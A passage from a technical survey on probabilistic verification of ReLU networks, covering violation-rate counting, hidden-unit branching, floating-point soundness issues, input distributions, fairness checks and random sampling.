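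### Splitting on hidden units

A patch may contain hundreds of pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would create more boxes than any computer could process. PREMAP can therefore also split a cell on a hidden unit, as many yes-or-no verifiers do. This removes the relaxation error at that unit.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses such splits to bound probabilities. Each subproblem, or branch, has a list of constraints, such as "unit 3 is on and unit 7 is off", and a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an input meets them and is safe. The program sums the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately over all branches. If the totals are too loose to answer the question, it takes the branch with the widest gap between its bounds, splits it on another unit and computes new linear bounds for both parts.

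The toy network needs only two splits. The table shows the bounds on the violation rate with the best slopes at each stage:

| Splits so far | Branches | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the whole square | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| first unit | on; off | 4.2% | 28.1% |
| second unit, where the first is on | on and on; on and off; off | 21.09% | 21.09% |

When the first unit is off, y is at most 0, so that branch contains no violations and needs no further split. When it is on, only the second unit needs a relaxation, and violations can occur only in the corner where x1 + x2 > 5/4. After the second split, every branch is linear, and the result is the true rate, 27/128. Dividing the inputs into boxes would never give this exact rate, because part of the violating region's border is slanted.

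In deeper networks, a constraint on a hidden unit is harder to use because the value z that enters a unit in the second layer is itself a piecewise linear function of the inputs, so the border between on and off can have many bends. BaB-prob replaces this border with linear lower and upper bounds on z. In a branch where the unit must be on, it computes the lower probability bound by counting only inputs for which the lower bound on z is at least zero, which guarantees that the unit is on. For the upper probability bound, it counts inputs for which the upper bound on z is at least zero, which means the unit may be on. BaB-prob treats the output f in the same way. If f is positive for safe inputs, it also requires the lower linear bound on f to be positive when computing the lower probability bound, and the upper linear bound on f to be positive when computing the upper probability bound.

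Inputs for which the sign of z is unclear widen the gap in both new branches. Wang and Tsiotras use the probability of such inputs as the unit's uncertainty level and base two selection rules on it:

- The layer-by-layer rule always splits an undecided unit in the earliest possible layer. All earlier units are then already on or off, so z is an exact linear function and the uncertainty level is zero.
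- The score-based rule ranks units by how much a split should improve the worst-case output bound, a score borrowed from yes-or-no verifiers. It then takes the highest-ranked unit whose uncertainty level is at most 1%.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete. It is sound because the branches divide up all inputs and each pair of bounds is valid. It is complete because a network has finitely many hidden units, and once a branch has no undecided units left, its two bounds are equal. The program must therefore reach a verdict after finitely many splits. Unlike PV, BaB-prob needs no assumption about outputs on the threshold. The number of branches can still grow to 2ⁿ for n hidden units, so the theorem does not guarantee a verdict in a practical amount of time.

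### Sampled probabilities in BaB-prob

The proof assumes that the program can compute the probability of each branch exactly. This is difficult because each branch is a polytope, and the experiments used normally distributed noise around a given input, often in hundreds of dimensions. Boetius and colleagues kept to boxes to avoid this difficulty. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimated each probability by Monte Carlo sampling, with 100,000 random inputs per estimate. Their reported verdicts therefore hold with a statistical confidence, although the theory is exact.

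Suppose the program declares that the probability of a safe output is at least η, based on an estimated lower bound that exceeds η by ε. With N samples per branch, Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives

confidence ≥ 1 − exp(−Nε² / (2V + 2ε/3))

where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over all branches and p is the branch's lower probability bound. With η = 95% and a single branch, a confidence of 99.99% requires the estimate to exceed 95% by about 0.3 percentage points. If the same total is spread over many small branches, V rises from about 0.05 to nearly 1, and the required margin grows to about 1.3 points. Splitting tightens the linear bounds but adds sampling error.

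Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts. That confidence is probably somewhat too high. The inequality applies to one check with a fixed set of branches, but the program checks again after every split and stops as soon as the estimate is high enough. Over 1,000 checks, the permitted chances of error would add up to about 10%. The formula also needs the true values of p, but the program uses its own estimates. Most verdicts are probably still right, especially those with a wide margin, but unlike PV's bounds, they are not proved.

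### Where each kind of split works better

Wang and Tsiotras compared BaB-prob with PV on networks from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The task was to decide within two minutes whether the output stays correct for at least 95% of the noisy inputs. The table gives the share of instances with a verdict:

| Test set | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, score-based |
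|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (handwritten digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| cifar100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7% | 52% | 57% |

The number of inputs explains most of the pattern. Twenty cuts can reduce every side of a five-input box to a sixteenth of its length, but they leave at least 764 sides of a 784-input box at full length. On the handwritten digits, an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits reached a verdict in 19% of cases, the same as PV, so cutting boxes seems not to have helped PV there. BaB-prob reached a verdict in every case, taking 1.8 seconds on average.

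The control tasks are an exception, since BaB-prob did slightly better there despite the small number of inputs. The test may also have put PV at a disadvantage. PV relies on processing very many cells in parallel, but both programs processed eight subproblems at a time on a fast graphics card. Larger batches might have raised PV's share, but they would hardly make up for hundreds of extra dimensions.

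Which of the two versions of BaB-prob works better depends on the type of network. On a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers of 1,024 units, BaB-prob decided 93% of cases with the layer-by-layer rule and 57% with the score-based rule. The score-based rule did better on convolutional networks, where one layer can contain tens of thousands of units. Most of those units matter little, so working through them in sequence wastes many splits. On one convolutional network with two hidden layers, BaB-prob decided 83% of cases with the score-based rule and 53% with the layer-by-layer rule, while PV decided none.

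Boxes therefore remain the better choice for the problems that the counting literature studies most, such as φ2 with its five inputs. They also let the program compute every probability exactly. Splitting on hidden units extends the approach to images, but so far only with probabilities estimated by sampling.

### Letting samples choose the cuts

ProbabilityBounds always cuts a box in the middle, but the border between safe and violating inputs rarely runs there. Four well-placed cells bound the toy network's violation rate more tightly than the 16 equal ones. The first cut is at x2 = 5/8. Everything below it is safe, which settles 62.5% of the square. Cuts at x1 = 1/4 and x1 = 5/8 then divide the upper part into three pieces. The left piece is safe, and the right piece violates the property everywhere except on its lower edge, which has no area. Only the middle piece is mixed, so the violation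 rate is between 14.1% and 28.1%. The gap is 14.1 points, compared with 25 points for the 16 cells.

Li and colleagues use sampling to find roughly where the border between safe and unsafe outputs runs. They first look for inputs close to the border. From these samples they build regression trees, which predict a number by dividing the inputs into boxes. The method uses these boxes as cells, computes its guaranteed range from them, and refines them in order of probability. As in PREMAP, an unlucky sample can make the range wider but cannot make it wrong. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu and on a controller for landing a rocket, and report a clear improvement over earlier methods.

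## Grid points, machine numbers or volume

The methods described so far measure different quantities. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues counts grid points, VerQ2 counts the values that a small device can store, and ProbabilityBounds measures volume. The original definition counts inputs, which works only if there are finitely many of them. For continuous regions, Marzari and colleagues treat the number of points as a proxy for volume in their ε-ProVe paper.

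*Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs* (Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar, 2014) gives a framework that covers both readings. Each variable has a range of allowed values and a measure of size, which is the number of elements for whole numbers and length for real numbers. With several variables, this becomes a number of points or a volume. In the paper's example, x and y lie between 1 and 10, and x is a solution if some y satisfies 2x + y ≤ 6. If x and y are whole numbers, the only solutions are 1 and 2, so the count is 2. If they are real numbers, every x from 1 to 2.5 is a solution, so the count is the length of that interval, 1.5.

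### Counting on a grid

Restricting the inputs to a grid puts the counting problem in #P. Each grid point can be written with a few digits per coordinate, and running the network once shows whether that point violates the property. A real number may need infinitely many digits, so the definition of #P does not cover counting over real inputs.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the grid, and the rate depends on the choice. For the toy network, with outputs above 1/4 as violations, the results are:

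| Step | Points | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 26 | 21.49% |
| 1/16 | 289 | 57 | 19.72% |
| 0.01 | 10,201 | 2,147 | 21.05% |
| none (volume) | – | – | 27/128 = 21.09% |

The grid lines cut the square into cells. Most cells are entirely safe or entirely in violation, and their corners represent them correctly. The error comes mainly from the cells crossed by the border between safe and violating inputs. At step 0.1 the border crosses 11 of the 100 cells, and at step 0.01 it crosses 75 of the 10,000. The errors, 0.39 and 0.05 percentage points, are much smaller than these shares because overcounts and undercounts largely cancel.

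They do not cancel at step 1/16, so that grid does worse than the coarser one. The border runs through 13 of its points, where the output is exactly 1/4 and therefore safe. If an output of 1/4 also counted as a violation, the count would rise to 70 of 289, or 24.22%. The volume would not change, because the border is a line and has no area.

Chistikov and colleagues bound this error using an earlier general result by Dyer and Frieze. If the region is a cube with d inputs, the grid has s steps per side, and the border lies on m flat surfaces, then the cells that the border cuts fill at most md²/s of the cube. For the toy network with step 0.01, the bound is 8%, about ten times the actual share.

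The number of steps needed per side therefore grows only moderately with the number of inputs, but the number of points grows exponentially. With 11 values per input, a grid has 121 points for two inputs, 161,051 for five and about 8 × 10²² for the 22 inputs of the robot navigation networks. A coarse grid also gives too much weight to the region's boundary. With five inputs and 11 values each, 63% of the points lie on the boundary, which has zero volume.

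### Measuring volume

Measuring violations by volume doesn't require choosing a grid resolution. The toy network's violation rate by volume is 27/128 whether the inputs are in metres or feet, and the rate on an evenly spaced grid approaches this value as the grid gets finer. Boetius and colleagues interpret #DNN-Verification this way, as the probability of a violation when every input in the region is equally likely.

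Computing a volume instead is also hard. Chistikov and colleagues cite a proof that computing the volume of a polytope is #P-complete even when a small error is allowed. The fraction that expresses an exact volume can also be extremely long.

This hardness carries over to ReLU networks. A polytope is the set of inputs x that satisfy some linear constraints a₁·x ≤ b₁, …, aₘ·x ≤ bₘ. The network

y = ReLU(a₁·x − b₁) + … + ReLU(aₘ·x − bₘ)

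outputs zero inside the polytope and a positive number outside it. If the safety condition is y > 0, the volume of the violations is the volume of the polytope. The reduction from logical formulas, which produces isolated violations, left the difficulty of computing volumes open, and this construction settles it for networks with a single hidden layer. The result matters only for very small errors, however, since random sampling gets within a percentage point of the true volume quickly for any number of inputs.

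### Counting machine numbers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the inputs of a deployed network as the numbers that its computing environment can represent. This set excludes most real numbers and depends on the number format. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the usual default is 32-bit floating point, but specialised chips may use 16 or even 8 bits. Counting these numbers is appealing because the list is finite and contains every input that the network can receive.

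In their 2023 paper, Marzari and colleagues assume a grid "without loss of generality", arguing that it can be as fine as machine precision allows. That argument requires machine numbers to be evenly spaced, but floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

A 32-bit (single-precision) number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. The exponent selects a block between two neighbouring powers of two, such as 1/2 to 1 or 1/4 to 1/2. Every block contains 2²³ numbers, about 8.4 million, however short it is. There are 127 blocks between 0 and 1, including a last one that reaches down to zero. Therefore, only one in 127 of the numbers between 0 and 1 is above 1/2, and more than half are below 10⁻¹⁸.

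Suppose we count each pair of single-precision inputs to the toy network once. Every violation has x2 above 1/2 (1 number in 127) and x1 above 1/4 (2 in 127), so the violation rate cannot exceed 2/127², or about 0.0124%. Counting block by block gives about 0.006%, some 3,500 times lower than the rate by volume.

Double precision makes the difference larger. It has 11 exponent bits and 1,023 blocks between 0 and 1, so the toy rate falls to about 0.00009%. The rate also depends on where the inputs lie relative to zero. If a developer adds 1 to both inputs and has the first layer subtract it again, the network computes the same function, but its inputs now run from 1 to 2, where single-precision numbers are evenly spaced, so the rate goes back up to 21.09%.

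The count of representable numbers is well defined, but as a safety measure it mostly reflects the number format. The assumption in the 2023 paper is harmless if "maximum resolution" means a fine, evenly spaced decimal grid. The count is then very close to the volume, but is no longer a count of the numbers the machine can read.

Some data have a natural grid. For example, a pixel in an ordinary digital image takes one of 256 evenly spaced values, although the network stores it as a floating-point number. For such inputs, counting over the values that the sensor can deliver makes more sense than counting over all machine numbers. Without such a grid, volume is the better default, at least until there is evidence about which inputs are more likely.

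### The resolution test on φ2

Marzari and colleagues tested how the resolution affects CountingProVe on property φ2 of ACAS Xu:

| Decimal places | Mean interval width (points) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 | 213 min |
| 3 | 2.83 | 242 min |
| 5 | 2.2 | 315 min |

They chose three decimal places as a compromise between accuracy and time. Using five narrows the interval by 0.63 points but takes 30% longer.

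The test is more informative about the algorithm than about the difference between a grid rate and a volume. Each grid has one true violation rate, and with perfect cuts CountingProVe would give an interval 1.38 points wide around it. The extra width at one decimal place probably arises because cuts can fall only between grid values. When a cell has only a few values along each input, often no cut divides the violations evenly, and uneven cuts spread out the estimates. Comparing the rates at each resolution would show the grid error, but the paper reports only widths and times.

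Raw counts are hard to interpret because they depend on the resolution far more than rates do. The 23,547 violations reported for network 2_7 are consistent with a two-input grid. On a five-input grid with 1,001 values per input, the same rate of 2.35% would be about 24 trillion points. The lower bound of 2.35% is unaffected, since the algorithm computes the rate first and the count is calculated from it.

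### Violations with no volume

A verifier can find a violation that a volume measurement misses. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x − 1/3) + ReLU(1/3 − x)

The network's output y is the distance from x to 1/3. If the safety condition is y > 0, the only violation is x = 1/3. A verifier that works over real numbers returns SAT, but the violation rate by volume is zero. Counting over any decimal grid or over machine numbers also gives zero, because neither includes 1/3. If the violation were at 1/2 instead, it would be on the grid, and the rate would be 1 in 11 at step 0.1 and 1 in 101 at step 0.01.

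So a volume of zero proves safety when the violation condition is a strict inequality, such as y > 1/4, but not in general. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if it exceeds 1/4 at some input, it also exceeds 1/4 at all inputs close enough to that one, and these fill some volume, however small. Violations can have zero volume only when an output exactly at the limit counts as a violation.

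Outputs exactly at the limit can also fill a large volume. In the toy network, both hidden units are off in the left triangle of the square, so y is exactly 0 on a quarter of the region. If the limit were 0 instead of 1/4, the violation rate would be 37.5% if only positive outputs counted as violations and 62.5% if zeros counted too. For φ2, the equivalent choice is whether "clear of conflict" counts as having the highest score when it ties with another advisory. A developer who reports a rate should state whether ties count as violations.

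### Rounding inside the network

The count can depend on how the computer rounds the network's intermediate results, as well as on the choice of inputs. An input that is safe in exact arithmetic can violate the property on the actual device. Manino and colleagues give an example using SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x. A proof that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

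Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They used image classifiers and a complete verifier, MIPVerify, which had proved that small changes to certain images would not alter the network's answer. They darkened each image until the proof only just held, then made tiny random changes to the allowed image closest to being misclassified. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. The number of failures also depended on how the software computed the layers. With the same weights, one method failed in 8 of 64 cases and another in 32.

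These errors occur close to the border, so they matter far more for a proof of zero violations than for a typical violation rate. Suppose rounding changes the toy network's output by up to one millionth, which is a generous allowance for 32-bit arithmetic. Only inputs with outputs that close to 1/4 can switch between safe and violating, so the violation rate changes by less than 0.0001 percentage points. The exception is a flat piece where the output equals the limit. If the limit were 0, any rounding error in the left triangle could change the status of a quarter of the square.

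*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a similar difference between ordinary and malicious networks. Murray tested a certifier that guarantees an image's label against all changes up to a given size. On three normally trained 32-bit networks, the search found false guarantees only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. It found none among ordinary 8-bit images and at the usual sizes of change. Murray then altered the networks by adding a huge constant to one layer and cancelling it in the next. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the rounding errors on a computer. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but up to 7.9% of the certified images had a counterexample.

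The worst cases are networks designed to behave differently on different machines. Computers can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 when evaluated from left to right, while double precision gives 1. Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden triggers. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same type of graphics card when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the triggers, so none was sound for the deployed network. A violation rate computed for the exact function would be equally misleading here, however narrow its bounds.

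If the order of the additions varies from run to run, the same input can be safe on one run and a violation on the next. Szász and colleagues require every possible output to meet the condition, so an input is a violation if any order of the calculation gives an output that fails it.

One remedy is to leave a margin for rounding. Murray's certifier proves an upper bound on the rounding error and requires the scores to be at least that much further apart. On handwritten digits, the share of images that it both certified and classified correctly fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On small colour photographs it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although additional measurements of the network recovered about half of the loss. A counter could likewise treat a cell as safe only if its outputs stay below the safety limit by more than the rounding error, and as violating only if they exceed the limit by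 more than that error.

Checking the program code directly would account for rounding exactly, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no verdict in the rest.

Quantized networks avoid much of the difficulty. Jia and Rinard point out that if all values are multiples of a large enough step, rounding the result to the nearest multiple removes the numerical error completely, so different machines agree on every output. The fixed-point numbers in such networks are also evenly spaced, so counting them does not give extra weight to inputs near zero. Downing and colleagues compute exact counts of this kind. If the toy network ran on a device that stored its inputs in steps of 1/16, the rate of 57 in 289 would be exact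 for that device, even though it is 1.4 percentage points below the rate by volume.

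## Uniform inputs or a realistic input distribution

The violation rate is the probability of a violation when every input in the region is equally likely. Under any other distribution, the probability of a violation may equal the violation rate for some networks, but not for all of them.

In the toy network, the probability of a violation depends heavily on how the inputs are weighted. All the violations have x2 above 5/8, so they lie in the upper half of the square and fill 42.19% of that half. If 90% of the inputs have x2 at most 1/2, with an even spread inside each half, the probability of a violation is 10% of 42.19%, or 4.2%. If 90% of the inputs fall in the upper half instead, it is 38.0%. The violation rate is 21.09% in both cases because the network and the region are the same.

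In general, if p(x) is the probability density of the inputs and Γ is the violation set,

violation probability = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over Γ

When p(x) is constant on the region, the integral of p(x) over the violating inputs is the violation rate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposes this integral as a measure of robustness because most applications can accept a small risk. It also notes that the integral is intractable, so every method has to avoid computing it directly.

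### What each method needs to know about the inputs

Methods that divide the region into boxes need the probability of each box. If the inputs are independent, this is a product:

P(box) = (F1(b1) − F1(a1)) × … × (Fd(bd) − Fd(ad))

Here the box runs from ai to bi along input i, and Fi(t) is the probability that input i is at most t. For a mixture of such distributions, the box's probability is a weighted average of the products. Boetius and colleagues also allow Bayesian networks, in which the distribution of each variable can depend on a few others. For example, the distribution of education can depend on age.

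Changing the input distribution does not change which cells are safe. Of the toy network's 16 equal cells from earlier, one is violating and four are mixed, all in the upper half. With uniform inputs, the violation probability is therefore between 6.25% and 31.25%. If only 10% of inputs fall in the upper half, each of its eight cells has a probability of 1.25%, and the bounds become 1.25% and 6.25%. If 90% do, the bounds become 11.25% and 56.25%. A developer can therefore try several distributions without running the verifier again, although the bounds will be wide if the mixed cells have a high probability.

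When a distribution has no upper or lower limit, PV, the program by Boetius and colleagues, cuts its range at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on. The part beyond the last cut soon has so little probability that the program stops selecting it.

Correlated normal (Gaussian) variables are harder, because there is no simple formula for the probability of a box. The solution is to add a linear layer in front of the network that computes them from independent standard normal variables u. For example, x1 = u1 and x2 = 0.8·u1 + 0.6·u2 both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In general, x = Au + μ has mean μ and covariance AAᵀ. PV then divides the space of u, where the probability of a box has a simple formula. The extra layer can turn a border that was parallel to the sides of the boxes into a slanted one, which takes more cuts.

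PV can also exclude impossible combinations of inputs, provided that linear inequalities describe the possible ones. It encloses the possible inputs in a box and computes

P(violation | possible) = P(violation and possible) / P(possible)

Methods that go through activation patterns have to integrate the density over polytopes. For weighted model integration, *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) avoids some of this computation with an approximate integrator that gives no statistical guarantee on its relative error. BaB-prob, which splits on hidden units, has an advantage when the inputs are normally distributed, because its linear bounds are then normally distributed too. However, Wang and Tsiotras still estimated the probabilities by sampling.

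Sampling methods need only independent draws from the input distribution, which could be recorded data, and not a formula for its density. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolbox that uses this approach. It computes how many samples are enough to check whether the outputs fall in the safe set with a required probability. If they miss the set too often, it finds how far the set would have to grow to meet that probability.

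### Conditions on several probabilities

PV can check a condition that combines several probabilities. Boetius and colleagues write the problem as

f(p1, …, pv) ≥ 0, where pi = P[gi(x, N(x)) ≥ 0]

Each gi describes an event, such as a violation, and f combines the events' probabilities. Checking that the violation probability is at most 5% requires only one probability, with f(p1) = 0.05 − p1. Because f may multiply and divide, this form can also express conditional probabilities and ratios.

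Demographic parity, a common fairness condition, needs four probabilities. Suppose a network decides who gets a loan. The condition requires

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ

where γ is often 0.8. No single decision can violate this condition, so there are no violating inputs to count. PV computes bounds on p1 = P(yes and disadvantaged), p2 = P(disadvantaged), p3 = P(yes and advantaged) and p4 = P(advantaged), and then checks whether

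(p1 · p4) / (p2 · p3) − γ ≥ 0

PV combines the four pairs of bounds by interval arithmetic. Suppose each group makes up half the population, p1 is between 10% and 16%, and p3 is between 18% and 22%. The ratio is between 0.45 and 0.89, so the bounds are too loose to show whether it reaches 0.8. Once further cuts lower the upper bound on p1 to 14%, the ratio is at most 0.78 and PV reports that the network fails the condition.

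FairSquare, an older program described in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), solves the same kind of problem with a logic solver. It finds non-overlapping boxes inside the set of interest and adds up their probabilities to raise a lower bound on the set's probability. The tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead samples people from a model of the population and discards those outside the group in question. It has a small chance of giving a wrong answer, while FairSquare in theory has none.

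Boetius and colleagues compared PV with FairSquare on three networks, each with one or two hidden units, that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tested each network with three input distributions and two fairness conditions, for a total of 18 problems. Both programs solved 14 of them, with a median time of 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare. PV solved the other four in 4 to 56 seconds, while FairSquare did not finish them within the 15-minute limit.

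PV found the networks fair in all 18 cases, but the input distributions included people with negative ages. Boetius and colleagues then limited the inputs to realistic ranges and ran PV again. One network that had passed all six of its tests now failed three, and PV reached no verdict on a fourth within 15 minutes. The network's earlier verdicts therefore depended partly on impossible inputs.

They also built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data on about 100,000 people. Its eight instances use between one and eight input variables, including sex, education and working hours. PV took more than an hour on the largest instance and between 16 seconds and 22 minutes on the other seven, whose networks all failed demographic parity between the sexes.

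Every variable in this benchmark is discrete, so a program can also try all combinations. In the experiment, this was faster than PV for up to three variables and slower for more. A more efficient version might be faster than PV for more than three variables. Seven variables have 31 million combinations, which is not many to run through a network with ten hidden units.

The input distribution for MiniACSIncome is a Bayesian network fitted to the same census data the networks were trained on. Boetius and colleagues advise against this in a real fairness check and recommend that experts construct the distribution. They add that an auditor could deliberately choose a distribution unfavourable to the network.

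### Earlier analytical methods

Before PV and BaB-prob, several methods computed violation probabilities without sampling or splitting. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) assumes that only the mean and covariance of the inputs are known. The method replaces each hidden unit with quadratic constraints on its input and output, which gives an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. It is sound but incomplete. It also scales poorly, and it ran out of memory or time in Wang and Tsiotras's experiments.

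PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, computes linear bounds on the output once and then finds the probability that each bound exceeds the limit. Over the whole toy square, these bounds put the violation rate between 4.2% and 66.7%. With 90% of the inputs in the lower half, the same bounds put the violation probability between 0.8% and 40%. For normally distributed inputs, each of these probabilities has a simple formula, even with thousands of inputs. PROVEN is therefore very fast, but it cannot tighten a loose bound. Wang and Tsiotras found that PROVEN took less than a fifth of a second per problem on average. It solved 49% of the problems with photographs, but only 10% of the ACAS Xu problems and none of the control tasks.

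Pilipovsky and colleagues (2023) used characteristic functions, which are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. They are convenient because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of the individual ones. Wang and Tsiotras object that the method assumes the units in each layer are independent. In the toy network, both hidden units depend on the same two inputs. Treating these units as independent gives a violation probability of 19.8% for uniform inputs instead of 21.1%. The method also takes too much computation for wide or deep networks.

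*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the whole distribution of the output instead of one probability.

### The case for each choice

The best argument for weighting inputs uniformly is that nobody has to guess a distribution. Two developers who agree on the input region will get the same violation rate, and neither can lower it by choosing a favourable distribution.

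Uniform weights also keep rare conditions from having almost no effect on the result. Suppose only one input in 10,000 has x2 above 1/2 in practice. The toy network's violation probability is then 0.004%, although the network violates the property on 42% of those rare inputs. If those inputs are the emergencies the system is meant to handle, the violation probability is misleadingly low. It is also misleadingly low if an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker can choose ones that rarely occur naturally.

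But a uniform distribution is still a distribution, and it depends on the region chosen. If x2 could run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the toy network's violation rate would halve to 10.5%, because the added inputs are all safe. Property φ2 sets a lower limit on the intruder's distance but no upper one, so the upper limit is the largest distance the network accepts. Raising that limit would change the violation rate without changing how the network behaves in any encounter.

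The violation rate also depends on the scale used for each input. Switching from metres to feet has no effect, but suppose x2 is a speed and another developer describes the same situations by kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. Weighting all energies equally gives more weight to high speeds and raises the violation rate from 21.1% to 35.2%, though neither scale is more neutral than the other.

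A uniform distribution also gives unrealistic inputs the same weight as realistic ones. In the φ2 region, one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder flies at no more than 60 feet per second, or about 41 miles per hour. Few real encounters are like this. For images, nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise, so we can learn almost nothing about photographs from a uniform violation rate over all of them.

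*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) argues for weighting inputs by a realistic distribution, because inputs in practice come from distributions that are not adversarial. The paper requires a network to be robust with probability at least 1 − ε, since requiring robustness on every input is too strict for practical networks.

The distribution can also come from a learned model. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) trains a flow model, which turns simple random variables into realistic data by a reversible calculation. The model is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so a verifier can analyse the two together. The most likely inputs, such as the top 99%, correspond to a ball in the space of the original random variables, and the verifier can limit its search to that ball. This avoids false alarms from meaningless inputs, but the quality of the result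 depends on how well the flow model matches the real distribution.

For a control system with a few inputs, we think it makes sense to report both the violation rate and the violation probability. The rate is easy to reproduce, and the probability is more relevant to actual use if there is good evidence for the input distribution. That evidence is harder to get when the network influences its later inputs, as a control policy does.

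### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Suppose a method computes the violation probability exactly for a density p, but the real inputs have density q. The error is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

|P(Γ) − Q(Γ)| ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

This follows from the definition, because the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set, and Γ is one such set. The distance between the uniform distribution and the one with 90% of its probability in the lower half is 0.4, so the violation probability could differ by up to 40 percentage points. For the toy network, it differs by 16.9 points.

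For small probabilities, even a slight error in the distribution matters. If the distance is 0.01, a proved violation probability of 0.1% guarantees only that the real one is at most 1.1%. A limit on the ratio of the densities is more useful here. If q(x) is never more than twice p(x), the real violation probability is at most 0.2%.

Ratios such as demographic parity can be more sensitive to changes in the input distribution. Suppose two groups of equal size have approval rates of 24% and 30%, which gives a ratio of 0.80. Moving 1% of the population from approved people in the disadvantaged group to approved people in the advantaged one changes the distribution by only 0.01 in total variation distance, but lowers the ratio to 0.72.

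*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends the semidefinite method to give guarantees that hold for all input distributions with a given mean and covariance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If this average is within the safety limit, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most ε. Unlike a violation probability, CVaR also reflects how serious the violations are.

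The guarantee is conservative because it covers so many distributions. If an output is normally distributed and the limit is three standard deviations above the mean, the output exceeds the limit with probability 0.13%. Under the worst distribution with the same mean and variance, the output reaches the limit with probability 10%.

We can also bound the violation probability for all distributions close to the assumed one. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper estimates which states a system can reach, but similar reasoning works for violations. Suppose the toy network's real input distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 of the uniform one. Then at most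 2% of inputs have to move by more than 0.05. Any other violation must come from a point within 0.05 of the violation set, and such points fill about 26% of the square, so the violation probability is at most about 28%.

The distribution of each input may be known even when the dependence between inputs is not. If both toy inputs are uniform, the violation probability is 21.1% when they are independent, 37.5% when they are always equal, and zero when x1 is always 1 − x2. It cannot exceed 37.5%, because every violation has x2 above 5/8.

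In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026), the user gives a list of intervals for each input, with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each interval. An imprecise copula limits how the inputs may depend on each other. The method passes all these limits through the network layer by layer, and the final bounds hold for every input distribution that satisfies the limits. The computation grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and the paper leaves an implementation to future work.

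A simpler check, for any method that divides the region into boxes, is to recompute the bounds with different weights on the boxes. If a developer knows only that between 10% and 90% of the toy inputs have x2 above 1/2, and assumes the inputs are spread evenly within each half, the violation probability is between 4.2% and 38.0%. This range is enough to reject the network if the limit is 1%, but not to decide whether it meets a limit of 10%.

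## Formal counting compared with plain random sampling

Plain random sampling is the simplest way to estimate a violation rate and takes only a few lines of code. On the standard test problems, it is also far faster than formal counters and usually more precise, so anyone who proposes a formal counter has to explain what it adds.

### How accurate a random sample is

If the violation rate is p, each independent draw is a violation with probability p, regardless of the network's structure. The distribution of the number of violations among n draws therefore depends only on n and p. A network with more inputs or hidden units makes each draw slower but does not make the estimate less accurate.

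Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the error. If p̂ is the sampled rate, then

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²)

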